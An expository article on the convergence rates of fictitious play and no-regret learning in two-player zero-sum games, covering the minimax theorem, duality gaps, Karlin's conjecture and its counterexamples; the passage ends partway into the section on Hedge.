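# How fast self-play and no-regret learning approximate the value of two-player zero-sum games

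## What does it mean to approximate the value of a zero-sum game?

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, two-handed poker or rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss. Every such game with finitely many strategies has a value, which is the average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can stop them from exceeding. In a small game, the value can be found with a few lines of algebra. In a large one, people often approximate it through repeated play, with each player adjusting to what the other has done so far. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, trace one of the earliest such schemes to a 1949 proposal by Brown; Robinson proved in 1951 that it converges. The number of rounds such a scheme needs depends on what "close to the value" means and what counts as a round.

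### Payoffs, mixed strategies and the value

The payoff matrix $A$ describes the whole game. Its m rows are the row player's actions, its n columns are the column player's actions, and each entry is the amount the column player pays the row player when they choose that row and column. The row player therefore wants large entries and the column player small ones. By convention, the entries lie between −1 and 1, and any finite game can be shifted and rescaled to fit this range. Adding a constant to every entry shifts the value by that constant and leaves the best strategies unchanged, as von Stengel shows in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022), and dividing every entry by a positive number only rescales the value.

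For rock-paper-scissors the table looks like this, with 1 for a win by the row player:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A player who always picks rock loses to paper, so it helps to randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. If the row player uses the mixture $x$ and the column player uses $y$, the expected payoff is $x^\top A y$, the average of the entries of $A$ weighted by the probability of each pair of actions. A best response to $y$ is an action with the best expected payoff against it. No mixture can beat the best single action, because a mixture's expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions. We can therefore find a strategy's worst case by checking each of the opponent's actions in turn. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who gives each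 action probability 1/3 has an expected payoff of 0 against any strategy. Both players can do this, so the value of the game is 0.

Symmetry did the work there. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, solve a lopsided game whose top row pays 3 and 0 and whose bottom row pays 1 and 4. With every payoff divided by 4, it becomes:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.75 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0.25 | 1 |

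Suppose first that neither player may randomise. The row player's safest action is bottom, which guarantees 0.25. The column player's safest action is left, which caps the loss at 0.75. Neither player can guarantee a better result, which leaves a gap between 0.25 and 0.75.

We can find the value by letting both players randomize. Suppose the column player chooses left with probability q. Top then gives the row player an expected payoff of 0.75q, and bottom gives 0.25q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.75q. The row player will choose whichever is larger. Since one rises with q and the other falls, the column player does best where they are equal, at q = 2/3, where both give 0.5. Now suppose the row player chooses top with probability p. Left then gives the row player 0.25 + 0.5p, and right gives 1 − p. The column player will choose whichever is smaller, so the row player does best where these are equal, at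 p = 1/2, where both again give 0.5. The value of the game is therefore 0.5, because the row player can guarantee at least that much and the column player can hold the row player to it.

It is no accident that the two calculations land on the same number. John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of games of strategy"), proved that they always do when each player has finitely many actions. This is the minimax theorem:

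$$\max_x \min_y \, x^\top A y \;=\; v \;=\; \min_y \max_x \, x^\top A y,$$

where $x$ and $y$ range over all mixed strategies and the common number $v$ is the value. Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, gives a helpful reading of the two sides. On the left, the row player commits to a mixture first and the column player replies to it with full knowledge of the probabilities. On the right, the order is the other way round. Moving second is normally an advantage, as the 0.25 and 0.75 above show, but once players may mix, committing first costs nothing, provided that the actual draw stays secret. (With infinitely many actions the equality can fail, and then there is no value to approach.)

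One half of the theorem is easy. Let u be the highest payoff the row player can guarantee, and v the lowest cap the column player can put on that payoff. When both play safe, the payoff is at least u and at most v, so u cannot exceed v. For the other half, von Stengel reproduces a half-page argument by Loomis that uses induction on the size of the table. Suppose both sides play their safest mixtures. If every row earns exactly v against the column player's mixture and every column yields exactly u against the row player's, then u and v both equal the payoff. Otherwise, some row earns less than v or some column yields more than u. The cases are symmetric, so suppose a row earns less than v. By induction, the game without that row has a value w, and w is at most u because losing an action cannot help the row player. If w were below v, the column player could blend a little of the smaller game's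 optimal mixture into the old one. This would push every remaining row below v, and a small enough blend would keep the deleted row below v too. But v is already the lowest possible cap, so w cannot be below v. Since w ≤ u ≤ v, all three are equal.

The minimax theorem also applies to games with many moves and chance events. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) describes how von Neumann reduced such games to a single choice by each player. He defined a strategy as a complete plan that specifies a decision for every situation the player might face, and he replaced chance events, such as the deal of the cards, with their expected payoffs. Each player then chooses one plan, and a table describes the game. The table can be very large. If a plan has to settle 30 yes-or-no decisions, there are 2³⁰ possible plans, so the table has more than a billion rows.

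### How close is close enough?

Suppose that some procedure delivers a pair of strategies, $x$ for the row player and $y$ for the column player, and that neither is quite optimal. The usual measure of the shortfall is the duality gap, which is what the best reply to $y$ earns minus what $x$ earns against its own best reply:

$$\mathrm{gap}(x,y) \;=\; \max_i \,(Ay)_i \;-\; \min_j \,(x^\top A)_j .$$

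The vector $Ay$ lists what each row earns against $y$, and $x^\top A$ lists what each column costs against $x$. The gap is never negative, and Abernethy and colleagues prove that it is zero exactly when the pair is an equilibrium, where neither player could gain by switching. In the lopsided game, suppose the row player mixes half and half while the column player always chooses left. The best reply to left is top, which earns 0.75, and the half-and-half mixture earns 0.5 whatever the column player does. The gap is therefore $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$, all of which comes from the column player's strategy.

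A pair with a gap of at most ε is an ε-equilibrium, and ε is the accuracy. Such a pair pins down the value in two lines:

$$\min_j \,(x^\top A)_j \;\le\; v \;\le\; \max_i \,(Ay)_i \quad \text{(no strategy guarantees more than } v \text{, or concedes less)};$$

$$\max_i \,(Ay)_i - \min_j \,(x^\top A)_j \;\le\; \varepsilon, \quad \text{so both ends lie within } \varepsilon \text{ of } v.$$

The midpoint of the two ends is within ε/2 of $v$. The strategy $x$ secures at least $v$ − ε, and $y$ concedes at most $v$ + ε. Computing the gap doesn't require knowing $v$, so the gap can be used to decide when to stop.

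Definitions of an ε-equilibrium vary slightly. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (Tsuchiya, 2026) instead requires that neither player alone can gain more than ε by switching strategies. The gap is the sum of the two possible gains, so a pair of strategies with gap ε meets this requirement, and a pair that meets it has a gap of at most 2ε. The difference in definitions can change ε by a factor of 2 when comparing results from different papers, but it doesn't change how the number of rounds grows with 1/ε.

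Knowing the value is a different thing from holding strategies that secure it. If a table is antisymmetric, so that swapping the players only flips the signs, its value is 0 and no calculation is necessary. Dantzig used this in 1951 to build a striking family of games. A linear program is the problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, and from any linear program Dantzig constructed an antisymmetric game. Everybody knows the value of that game. But an optimal strategy for it, if it gives the last action positive probability, turns after rescaling into an optimal solution of the linear program. So the strategies can be as hard to find as the solution of a general linear program while the value comes free. (Dantzig's construction has a hole, since an optimal strategy that never uses the last action may be uninformative; von Stengel closes it with an extra row.)

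The average payoff can equal the value of the game even when both players play badly. If both always choose rock in rock-paper-scissors, they tie every time, and their average payoff is exactly the value. Yet paper would beat either of them, and the duality gap is 2, the largest possible. A payoff that settles near $v$ is therefore weak evidence that either player has learned to play well, and the duality gap is safer to track.

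A small gap does not guarantee that the strategies resemble the exact equilibrium. In a two-by-two game that pays 0.01 when the players match and 0 when they do not, the only equilibrium is for both to mix half and half. But every pair of strategies has a gap of at most 0.01, because all payoffs lie between 0 and 0.01, so even two players who never vary their choice are at a 0.01-equilibrium. Strategies close to the equilibrium do have a small gap. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for payoffs between −1 and 1, the gap is at most twice the distance to equilibrium, where the distance is the total probability, summed over both players, that would have to move to other actions. A small gap is enough for someone who only wants to play safely, but it may not be for someone who wants to know what the equilibrium looks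 like.

### Self-play, and which strategy to keep

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes self-play as agents interacting with copies or past versions of themselves. For a zero-sum game, it is convenient to use the term slightly more broadly, to mean that both players' strategies come from learning rules that train against each other. The two rules may differ, and the players may have different numbers of actions.

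Each round of self-play produces a pair of strategies, called an iterate. After T rounds, two natural candidates for the answer are the last iterate, which is the pair from the latest round, and the average iterate, which is the mean of each player's strategies so far. These can be very far apart. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players both repeat the cycle rock, paper, scissors. After 300 rounds, each player's average strategy gives each move probability one third, so the average iterate has a gap of zero. The last iterate is scissors against scissors, which has a gap of 2, and the gap will still be 2 after 3 million rounds.

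Most classical guarantees, including those based on regret, concern the average strategy. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by playing the best single action in hindsight in every round. A player can use the average without computing it by drawing a past round at random and playing that round's strategy, but this requires storing the strategies from all past rounds. A claim that "play converges" could refer to either the average or the last iterate, and a convergence rate for one does not by itself establish a rate for the other.

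### What counts as an iteration?

Counts of iterations are hard to compare for a more mundane reason, which is that the word covers quite different amounts of work.

In Brown's scheme, each player computes one best response per iteration. This requires only a best-response oracle, a procedure that returns a best or nearly best action against a given mixed strategy. If the payoff table is available, each best response takes little computation. The opponent's record grows by one action per round, so the row player can keep a running total for each row and update the totals by adding one column. Without the table, finding one best response may itself be a large search problem.

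Much of the recent theory counts matrix-vector queries. In *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity*, Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2026) assume that the algorithm knows the number of actions but not their payoffs. It may submit a pair of strategies, $x$ and $y$, and it gets back $Ay$ and $x^\top A$, the expected payoffs of every action on both sides. One such query reveals a best response for each player and the duality gap, so it provides much more information than an oracle that returns a single action. It can also take more computation. On a table with 500 actions a side, the running totals of the previous paragraph need 1,000 entries per round, while a query about two arbitrary mixtures involves all 250,000. Karmarkar and colleagues note that their savings in queries do not immediately yield savings in running time or memory.

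A learner may get less information than this. If the players only draw one action each and see the result, an iteration gives one sampled payoff, a single entry of the table. The average of N such draws can be off by about 1/√N, so it takes many samples to estimate what one matrix-vector query would return exactly. In games with many moves, such as poker, an iteration is often a pass over the game tree, a diagram of every way the game can unfold. A full pass visits every position once, so its running time depends on the size of the tree, and it can update a strategy without listing the billions of complete plans.

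Another difference, which Tsuchiya points out, is that only the strategies the algorithm outputs at the end are evaluated when we count queries, whereas regret accumulates over every round. An algorithm measured by its query count can therefore try bad strategies to gain information without the losses that would add to a player's regret.

### Why iterate at all?

A small game whose table is available needs no approximation, because linear programming can solve it exactly. The row player chooses the mixture $x$ that makes u as large as possible, where u is a number that the expected payoff must reach against every column. In the lopsided game, the row player maximises u subject to 0.25 + 0.5p ≥ u and 1 − p ≥ u. The column player's problem is the mirror image (its "dual"), and standard solvers return the exact value and both optimal strategies.

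A solver of this sort needs the whole table as input, which is not always possible. In a game of any real depth, a table with a row for every complete plan is too large to write down. In other cases, the table exists in principle but can be accessed only through queries. Iterative methods need only a strategy for each player and some running totals. They can also stop early, with a known error if the gap at that point is computable.

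To compare the different rates, we can use a game with 1,000 actions for each player, payoffs between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.01. The payoff table has a million entries. The gap for any pair of strategies is at most 2, and the task is to reduce it to 0.01, which is 0.5% of the range between the worst and best possible payoffs. Iterative methods aren't necessary for a game of this size, since an ordinary computer can solve the linear program directly, but the example is still useful for comparing them.

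## How fast does fictitious play reach the value?

In fictitious play, each player best responds in every round to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. Brown's 1949 RAND report, *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, described several such procedures, some in continuous time and others in discrete steps for a digital computer. Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that the players in Brown's 1951 paper update in turn, whereas modern game theorists have them update simultaneously.

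Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ count how often each player has used each action in the first t rounds. In the next round, the row player picks a row $i$ and the column player a column $j$ with

$$i \in \arg\max_i \,(A y_t)_i, \qquad j \in \arg\min_j \,(x_t^\top A)_j ,$$

and each adds one to the count of the chosen action. The strategies on offer after t rounds are the frequencies $x_t/t$ and $y_t/t$. The vector $Ay_t$ holds each row's running total against the column player's past actions. Nothing has happened before round one, so the first choice is arbitrary.

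### Rock-paper-scissors, run by run

Suppose both players begin with rock and settle every tie in the order rock, paper, scissors. The game is antisymmetric, so the two players always make the same choice and one list of totals serves for both. A play of rock adds 1 to the total for paper and subtracts 1 from the total for scissors, and the other actions work the same way around the cycle. The players then repeat each action for a while before they move on to the next:

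| Action | Rounds in the run | Rounds so far | Totals for rock, paper, scissors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, −1 | 2.00 |
| Paper | 3 | 4 | −3, 1, 2 | 1.00 |
| Scissors | 5 | 9 | 2, −4, 2 | 0.44 |
| Rock | 7 | 16 | 2, 3, −5 | 0.38 |
| Paper | 9 | 25 | −7, 3, 4 | 0.32 |
| Scissors | 11 | 36 | 4, −8, 4 | 0.22 |

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives exact formulas for this pattern. The run lengths are the successive odd numbers, so r runs take r² rounds. The best total goes up by one in two of every three runs, so after r runs it is about 2r/3. In an antisymmetric game with matching play, the duality gap after t rounds is twice the best total divided by t. Here that is about 4/(3r), or 4/(3√t), which falls to 0.01 after roughly 18,000 rounds.

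The runs get longer because the next action starts further behind the leader each time. At round 36, rock's total is 4 and paper's is −8. Playing rock doesn't change rock's total and adds 1 to paper's, so paper needs 13 rounds to get ahead. When the best total is B, a run therefore lasts on the order of B rounds. Each run raises the best total by at most one, so reaching B takes on the order of B² rounds. Almost everything known about the speed of fictitious play comes from working out how much the best total gains and how many rounds that gain takes.

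### Robinson's induction

In *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, Robinson (1951) proved that the gap goes to zero in every finite zero-sum game, whether the players move together or in turn and however they break ties. Her proof removes one action at a time. She also remarked that taking turns seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

The total gap is t times the gap, which equals the highest row total minus the lowest column total. We divide the history into blocks of L rounds and consider a block in which every row and every column is a best response at some point. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, no total changes by more than L during the block. Each row's total equals the highest row total at some point in the block, so it is within 2L of the highest at the end. Likewise, every column total ends within 2L of the lowest. The lowest row total never exceeds the highest column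 total, by the easy half of the minimax theorem with the players' roles exchanged. The total gap is therefore at most 4L at the end of the block, whatever happened before it.

In each remaining block, some row or column is never a best response, so nobody plays it. The play in that block is therefore also a stretch of fictitious play in the smaller game without that action. If L is large enough for every smaller game to reach accuracy ε/2, the total gap grows by at most εL/2 during the block.

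Now take the last block of the first kind. The total gap is at most 4L when it ends and grows by at most ε/2 per round afterwards, so after t rounds it is below 4L + εt/2. That is less than εt once t reaches 8L/ε. (A history with no block of the first kind obeys the same bound.)

So a game needs at most 8/ε times as many rounds as its subgames need for accuracy ε/2. Reducing an m-by-n table to a single entry, where the gap is zero from the start, takes deleting m + n − 2 rows and columns, and each deletion contributes a factor of order 1/ε. The full game therefore needs at most on the order of $(1/ε)^{m+n-2}$ rounds. Shapiro published the corresponding rate, a gap of order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$, in *Note on a computation method in the theory of games* (1958).

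For two actions a side, this is the same square-root rate as in rock-paper-scissors. For the running example, with 1,000 actions a side and ε = 0.01, the exponent is 1,998 and the bound is about 10³⁹⁹⁶ rounds, ignoring the constant. Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein (2013), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play*, report a hidden factor of 2 to the power m + n in the bound on the gap. Including that factor gives a number of rounds with more than a million digits. The guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice for a game this large, but for decades it was the only one that covered all finite games.

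### The value can arrive before the strategies do

Robinson's theorem is about payoffs, and the players' frequencies can be far from equilibrium while the gap is already small. Brandt and colleagues construct a game with three actions in which action 2 beats action 1 by 1 point, while action 3 beats both of the others by only $2^{-k}$. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose action 3. If both start with action 1, then after the first round action 2 has a total of 1 and action 3 has $2^{-k}$. Both players switch to action 2 and keep playing it, because its total remains 1 and action 3 gains only $2^{-k}$ per round. With k = 20, they go more than a million rounds without playing action 3. Yet the best total stays at 1 throughout, so the gap after t rounds is 2/t, which is already down to 0.002 after 1,000 rounds.

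The frequencies may also never settle. In a game whose top row pays 1, 0 and 1/4 and whose bottom row pays 0, 1 and 1/4, the value is 1/4, and the row player can secure it by playing top with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. While the frequency of top is strictly inside that range, the column player chooses the third column, which pays both rows the same. The row with the higher total payoff against past play therefore stays ahead, and the row player repeats it until the frequency leaves the range. The column player then switches to a column that favours the other row, and the frequency starts to move back. It swings back and forth forever, and each crossing of the range takes about twice as many rounds as all earlier play. Moon (2026) proves in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that no tie-breaking rule makes the frequencies converge when a player starts without prior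 beliefs and has a whole region of equilibrium strategies, all of which use every action.

### Karlin's conjecture and the question of ties

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap falls like $t^{-1/2}$ in every finite zero-sum game. Ignoring constants, that would mean about 10,000 rounds in the running example. No faster rate could hold in general, because there is a lower bound of that order even for matching pennies, the two-action game in which one player wants to match and the other to differ. Washburn (2001), in *A New Kind of Fictitious Play*, described square-root convergence as typical of computational experience and mentioned a proof by Zafra with an unresolved technical objection.

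One obstacle to proving a rate is that fictitious play is easy to exploit. Abernethy and colleagues explain that an opponent who knew the rule could make the player's regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The standard theory of low-regret learning therefore gives no guarantee, and any proof has to use the fact that the opponent follows the same naive rule.

Karlin also did not specify how to break ties. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, showed that in the game given by the n-by-n identity matrix, the gap can fall as slowly as $t^{-1/n}$ if an adversary breaks the ties. In this game, the row player earns 1 for matching the column player's action and 0 otherwise, so the row player's best responses are the actions the column player has used most, and the column player's are those the row player has used least.

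The construction builds each game's slow history out of the history for one action fewer. With three actions, a cycle starts when the row player has used all of them equally often and the column player has used action 3 the most. The row player now repeats action 3, while the column player avoids it and plays actions 1 and 2 until all three of the column player's counts are level. The row player is then indifferent among all three actions, and the column player is indifferent between 1 and 2. The adversary can therefore have both players play a slow history of the two-action game on actions 1 and 2 until the row player's counts are level again and the cycle can restart. The total gap grows by exactly as much as the embedded history produces. Some padding is necessary to make the lengths fit. The resulting rate is $t^{-1/2}$ for two actions, $t^{-1/3}$ for three, and so on.

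This nearly matches Robinson's bound, whose exponent for an n-by-n game is 1/(2n − 2). But it requires an adversary who sees the whole history and intervenes repeatedly, which is hard to call natural play. Daskalakis and Pan distinguished Karlin's strong conjecture, which they had refuted, from a weak one in which players break ties at random or in a fixed order. In their simulations with random tie-breaking, the rate appeared to be square-root, even on the identity matrix.

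Abernethy and colleagues then proved the weak conjecture for every square payoff matrix with positive entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, provided each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. The gap is at most a constant times the largest entry divided by √t, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of actions. The proof uses the same argument as for rock-paper-scissors. Play alternates between two kinds of phase. Each pair of phases lasts at least as long as the current total gap, and the total gap rises by at most a constant per pair. Since the identity matrix belongs to this class, the slow rate on it comes entirely from the tie-breaking.

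A second positive case is a generalised rock-paper-scissors, in which each action in a cycle beats one neighbour and loses to the other, by amounts that can vary around the cycle. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proved the square-root rate for this game with any number of actions. The result holds even if an adversary breaks the ties, as long as both players start from the same strategy and make the same choices throughout. The proof shows that play keeps cycling through the actions in order, which makes the best total grow at a regular pace.

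### Slow convergence without ties

Wang also refuted the weak conjecture, using a game in which each player has ten actions and the gap falls like $t^{-1/3}$. No ties occur after the first step, so no tie-breaking rule can make the gap fall faster.

Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Both players stay within one copy for a long phase before moving to the next, cycling through the three in order. Phase k lasts on the order of k² rounds and raises the best total by order k. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, such gains would become harder to achieve as the best total rose. Here, while a copy is idle, the payoffs between copies undo the imbalance accumulated inside it, so when play returns, the copy behaves almost as if play had just begun. After k phases, the best total is of order k² and the number of rounds t is of order k³, so the gap is of order 1/k, or $t^{-1/3}$.

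While the first copy is active, the best total in the second rises steadily and the best total in the third falls. The second copy's best total must overtake the first's in exactly the round when the phase should end. Wang found suitable payoffs by brute-force computer search. The tenth action is included only for the first round, when it gives the other totals the right starting values and small offsets that prevent later ties.

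The slowdown is modest at moderate accuracy. Wang's formulas for the nine-action core, with its starting values, give a gap of 0.01 after about 100,000 rounds, compared with 18,000 for plain rock-paper-scissors. Reaching a gap of 0.0001 takes about 50 billion rounds, compared with 180 million. A simulation that stopped at a gap of 0.01 could easily miss the difference in exponent, which may be part of why the conjecture looked plausible for so long.

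Whether the cube root was the worst case remained open until November 2026. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) constructed, for every integer k ≥ 2, a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap falls at exactly the rate $t^{-1/k}$. Both players start with a prescribed action, and every later best response is unique. So no single exponent c > 0 guarantees a rate of $t^{-c}$ for all finite games. The researchers developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

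| k | Actions a side | Gap | Rounds for a gap of 0.01, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | $t^{-1/2}$ | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 11 | $t^{-1/3}$ | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 31 | $t^{-1/5}$ | 10¹⁰ |
| 8 | 76 | $t^{-1/8}$ | 10¹⁶ |
| 30 | 956 | $t^{-1/30}$ | 10⁶⁰ |

The game in the last row is roughly as large as the one in the running example. The constants depend on the game and could be small once the payoffs are scaled to between −1 and 1, so 10⁶⁰ illustrates the effect of the exponent and is not a forecast.

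### How the slow games work

In plain rock-paper-scissors, the trailing totals fall further behind the best total, which lengthens the runs and makes the best total rise more and more slowly. The new games interrupt this process with extra actions that come into play after a stretch of rock-paper-scissors. While these actions are in play, the gaps between the totals for rock, paper and scissors shrink to what they were much earlier, but the best total does not fall. Play then returns to rock-paper-scissors with short runs, and the best total rises quickly again.

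For the step from k = 2 to k = 3, number the stretches q = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Stretch q consists of q cycles of rock-paper-scissors, with the run lengths that cycles q to 2q − 1 would have had in the plain game. Each cycle takes on the order of q rounds and raises the best total by one, so the stretch takes on the order of q² rounds and raises it by q. The totals are now as spread out as they would be at the start of cycle 2q. A reset, which also takes on the order of q² rounds, brings them back to the spread for cycle q + 1, ready for the next stretch. Adding up the first Q stretches gives

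$$\text{best total} \sim Q^2, \qquad t \sim Q^3, \qquad \text{gap} \sim \frac{Q^2}{Q^3} = \frac{1}{Q} \sim t^{-1/3}.$$

In plain rock-paper-scissors, the best total is of order Q after Q² rounds. The resets increase both the total and the number of rounds by a factor of order Q, so the gap is still of order 1/Q but takes Q³ rounds to reach instead of Q².

The construction is difficult because the payoffs are fixed in advance and each switch must be to an action that is a best response. An "endpoint" action ends the stretch. Its payoffs copy those of the action that leads at the start of each cycle, plus a correction that tracks how many cycles remain. As a result, its total stays below the highest total throughout the stretch and rises just above it when the last cycle is complete. One play of the endpoint action makes the first reset action the best response. An early group of reset actions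 lowers the totals for rock, paper and scissors so that they can't become best responses again too soon, and a late group then raises them to the pattern that the next stretch requires.

Antisymmetry complicates this because the payoff that determines how playing a reset action changes rock's total also determines, with its sign reversed, how playing rock changes the reset action's total during the stretch. The same payoffs must therefore restore the old actions during the reset and keep the reset actions out of play before it. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono write all the totals and run lengths as polynomials in q and match their coefficients, so that one fixed payoff table works for every sufficiently late stretch.

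The same construction can then be repeated with the enlarged game in place of rock-paper-scissors. Going from $t^{-1/k}$ to $t^{-1/(k+1)}$ adds one endpoint action and two groups of k + 1 reset actions. Counting the three original actions and a setup action that both players use only in the first round, the game with rate $t^{-1/k}$ has (k + 1)² − 5 actions. Wang's game needed three copies of the smaller one. Repeating a construction that keeps several copies would make the number of actions grow exponentially in k, but this construction keeps only one, so the number grows quadratically.

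### Continuous time, optimism and greedy steps

The square-root loss comes from moving in whole rounds. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) prove in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* that if both players shift a fraction η of their probability to their current best responses, and these are still best responses afterwards, the gap is multiplied by exactly 1 − η. Fictitious play after t rounds has η = 1/(t + 1), so the gap goes from g to gt/(t + 1), and the total gap (the gap times the number of rounds) doesn't change. The total gap can therefore grow only in rounds where a best response changes.

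In continuous time, the players switch at the moment two actions tie, and the total gap never grows. The gap itself therefore falls like 1/t, as Harris (1998) established in *On the Rate of Convergence of Continuous-Time Fictitious Play*. According to Markakis and Santorinaios, Harris claimed that the discrete version would converge at the same rate. It doesn't, because a player who acts in whole rounds overshoots the tie before switching, and the overshoots add up.

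Optimistic fictitious play tries to anticipate the switch. Each player counts the opponent's latest action twice, so that the row player maximises

$$(A y_t)_i + (A e_{j})_i ,$$

where $e_j$ stands for the column just played. This amounts to guessing that the opponent will repeat the last action. Whenever the totals with the guess included have the same leaders as the true totals one round later, the total gap cannot rise. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism Without Regularization*, prove that it stays below a constant forever, which gives a gap of order 1/t, under any tie-breaking rule. But the proof covers only two-by-two games with a unique equilibrium in which both players mix. For larger games the evidence is experimental: over 10,000 rounds on 15-by-15 versions of the identity matrix and rock-paper-scissors, the total gap stayed roughly constant while that of ordinary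 fictitious play grew like √t. The same paper shows that having the players take turns, as Brown originally did, does not bring a comparable gain. In matching pennies, from nearly all starting points, the regret of the alternating version still grows at least as fast as √t.

Markakis and Santorinaios change the step size. In ordinary fictitious play, the newest best response gets weight 1/(t + 1). A greedy player would instead choose the weight that makes the gap smallest, but this can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start at rock, the best weight on paper is 2/3, which leaves a mixture of one third rock and two thirds paper. Paper and scissors are then tied as best responses. If the players break the tie in favour of paper, any further step widens the gap, so the greedy weight stays at zero.

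Almost greedy fictitious play avoids this by requiring a weight of at least δ, a small positive number, so that play always moves off the tie. With a suitable δ, the gap falls like 1/(κT) after T rounds in any finite zero-sum game, where κ depends on the payoff matrix. Unlike the result for optimistic play, this holds for games of every size, but κ can differ greatly between games, so the theorem doesn't give a single bound for all games with 1,000 actions. In experiments on random games with n actions a side, the gap was of order n/T. Each round also takes more computation than in ordinary fictitious play because the players have to search for the best weight. They have to search jointly because the gap depends on both strategies.

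### How slow can it be?

For ordinary fictitious play with adversarial tie-breaking, the worst case is known up to a factor of about two in the exponent: Daskalakis and Pan's example has 1/n and Robinson's bound has 1/(2n − 2). When ties follow a fixed rule or never occur, the range is far wider. Solving n = (k + 1)² − 5 for k shows that the slowest games constructed so far converge at

$$t^{-1/(\sqrt{n+5}\,-\,1)} = t^{-\Theta(1/\sqrt{n})},$$

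where Θ means "of the order of", while the best upper bound is still Robinson's $t^{-1/(2n-2)}$. At the size of the running example, and with constants ignored, that leaves the worst case somewhere between 10⁶⁰ and 10³⁹⁹⁶ rounds. Nobody has found a family of games that closes the distance by converging at $t^{-\Theta(1/n)}$ without an adversary's help, nor a proof that none exists. It is also unknown which properties of a payoff matrix guarantee the square-root rate that Karlin expected.

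## Why does low regret lead to the value, and after how many rounds?

In fictitious play, a player switches completely from one action to another as soon as the other action's total is higher, and there is no useful speed guarantee that holds for every game. A player who shifts probability gradually can keep their regret low against any opponent, and when both players have low regret, their average strategies are close to equilibrium. With n actions per player, this takes at most 8 ln n/ε² rounds. In the running example that is about 553,000 rounds, regardless of the payoffs in the table.

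### From regret to the duality gap

Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the strategies in round t. The row player's regret is what the best single row would have earned over T rounds, minus what the row player did earn. The column player's regret is what they paid, minus what the best single column would have cost:

$$R^{\text{row}} = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^T (Ay_t)_i - \sum_{t=1}^T x_t^\top A y_t, \qquad R^{\text{col}} = \sum_{t=1}^T x_t^\top A y_t - \min_j \sum_{t=1}^T (x_t^\top A)_j .$$

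One player's income is the other's expense, so the actual payoffs cancel when we add the two:

$$R^{\text{row}} + R^{\text{col}} = \max_i \sum_t (Ay_t)_i - \min_j \sum_t (x_t^\top A)_j .$$

Expected payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, so the total payoff of row i over the T rounds is T times its payoff against the average strategy $\bar y$. The same holds for the columns and $\bar x$, which gives

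$$R^{\text{row}} + R^{\text{col}} = T\,\Big(\max_i (A\bar y)_i - \min_j (\bar x^\top A)_j\Big) = T \cdot \mathrm{gap}(\bar x, \bar y).$$

The duality gap of the average strategies therefore equals the sum of the two players' regrets divided by T. If both regrets grow more slowly than T, the gap goes to zero. The players can use different rules, and neither needs to know how the other chooses. In fictitious play, the "total gap" is this same sum of regrets.

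Low regret for one player is not enough. Tsuchiya gives a simple example in which the column player mixes all columns equally in every round. The row player mixes all rows equally in the first round, learns which row does best against the column player's mixture, and plays that row from then on. The row player's regret never exceeds 2, but the column player's average strategy is still the uniform mixture, even if that is a bad strategy.

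The identity also leads to a short proof of the minimax theorem. Suppose each player has a rule that keeps regret low against every opponent. Then

$$\min_y \max_i (Ay)_i \;\le\; \max_i (A\bar y)_i \;=\; \min_j (\bar x^\top A)_j + \mathrm{gap}(\bar x,\bar y) \;\le\; \max_x \min_j (x^\top A)_j + \mathrm{gap}(\bar x,\bar y).$$

We can make the gap as small as we like, so the left-hand side is at most $\max_x \min_j (x^\top A)_j$. The easy half of the theorem gives the opposite inequality, so the two are equal. Freund and Schapire published a version of this proof in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996), with a best-responding opponent in place of the second learner, and returned to it in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999).

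Rules with low regret are much older. Freund and Schapire credit them to Blackwell (1956), who extended the minimax theorem to vector payoffs, and Hannan (1957), whose rule requires the player to know the whole table in advance. Blackwell's theorem also underlies regret matching, a no-regret rule common in poker programs.

### Hedge

Hedge needs only the payoffs seen so far. The row player keeps a running total for each row, as in fictitious play, but plays every row with a probability that grows exponentially with its total:

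$$x_{t}(i) = \frac{\exp\big(\eta\, G_{t-1}(i)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\eta\, G_{t-1}(k)\big)}, \qquad G_{t-1}(i) = \sum_{s<t} (Ay_s)_i .$$

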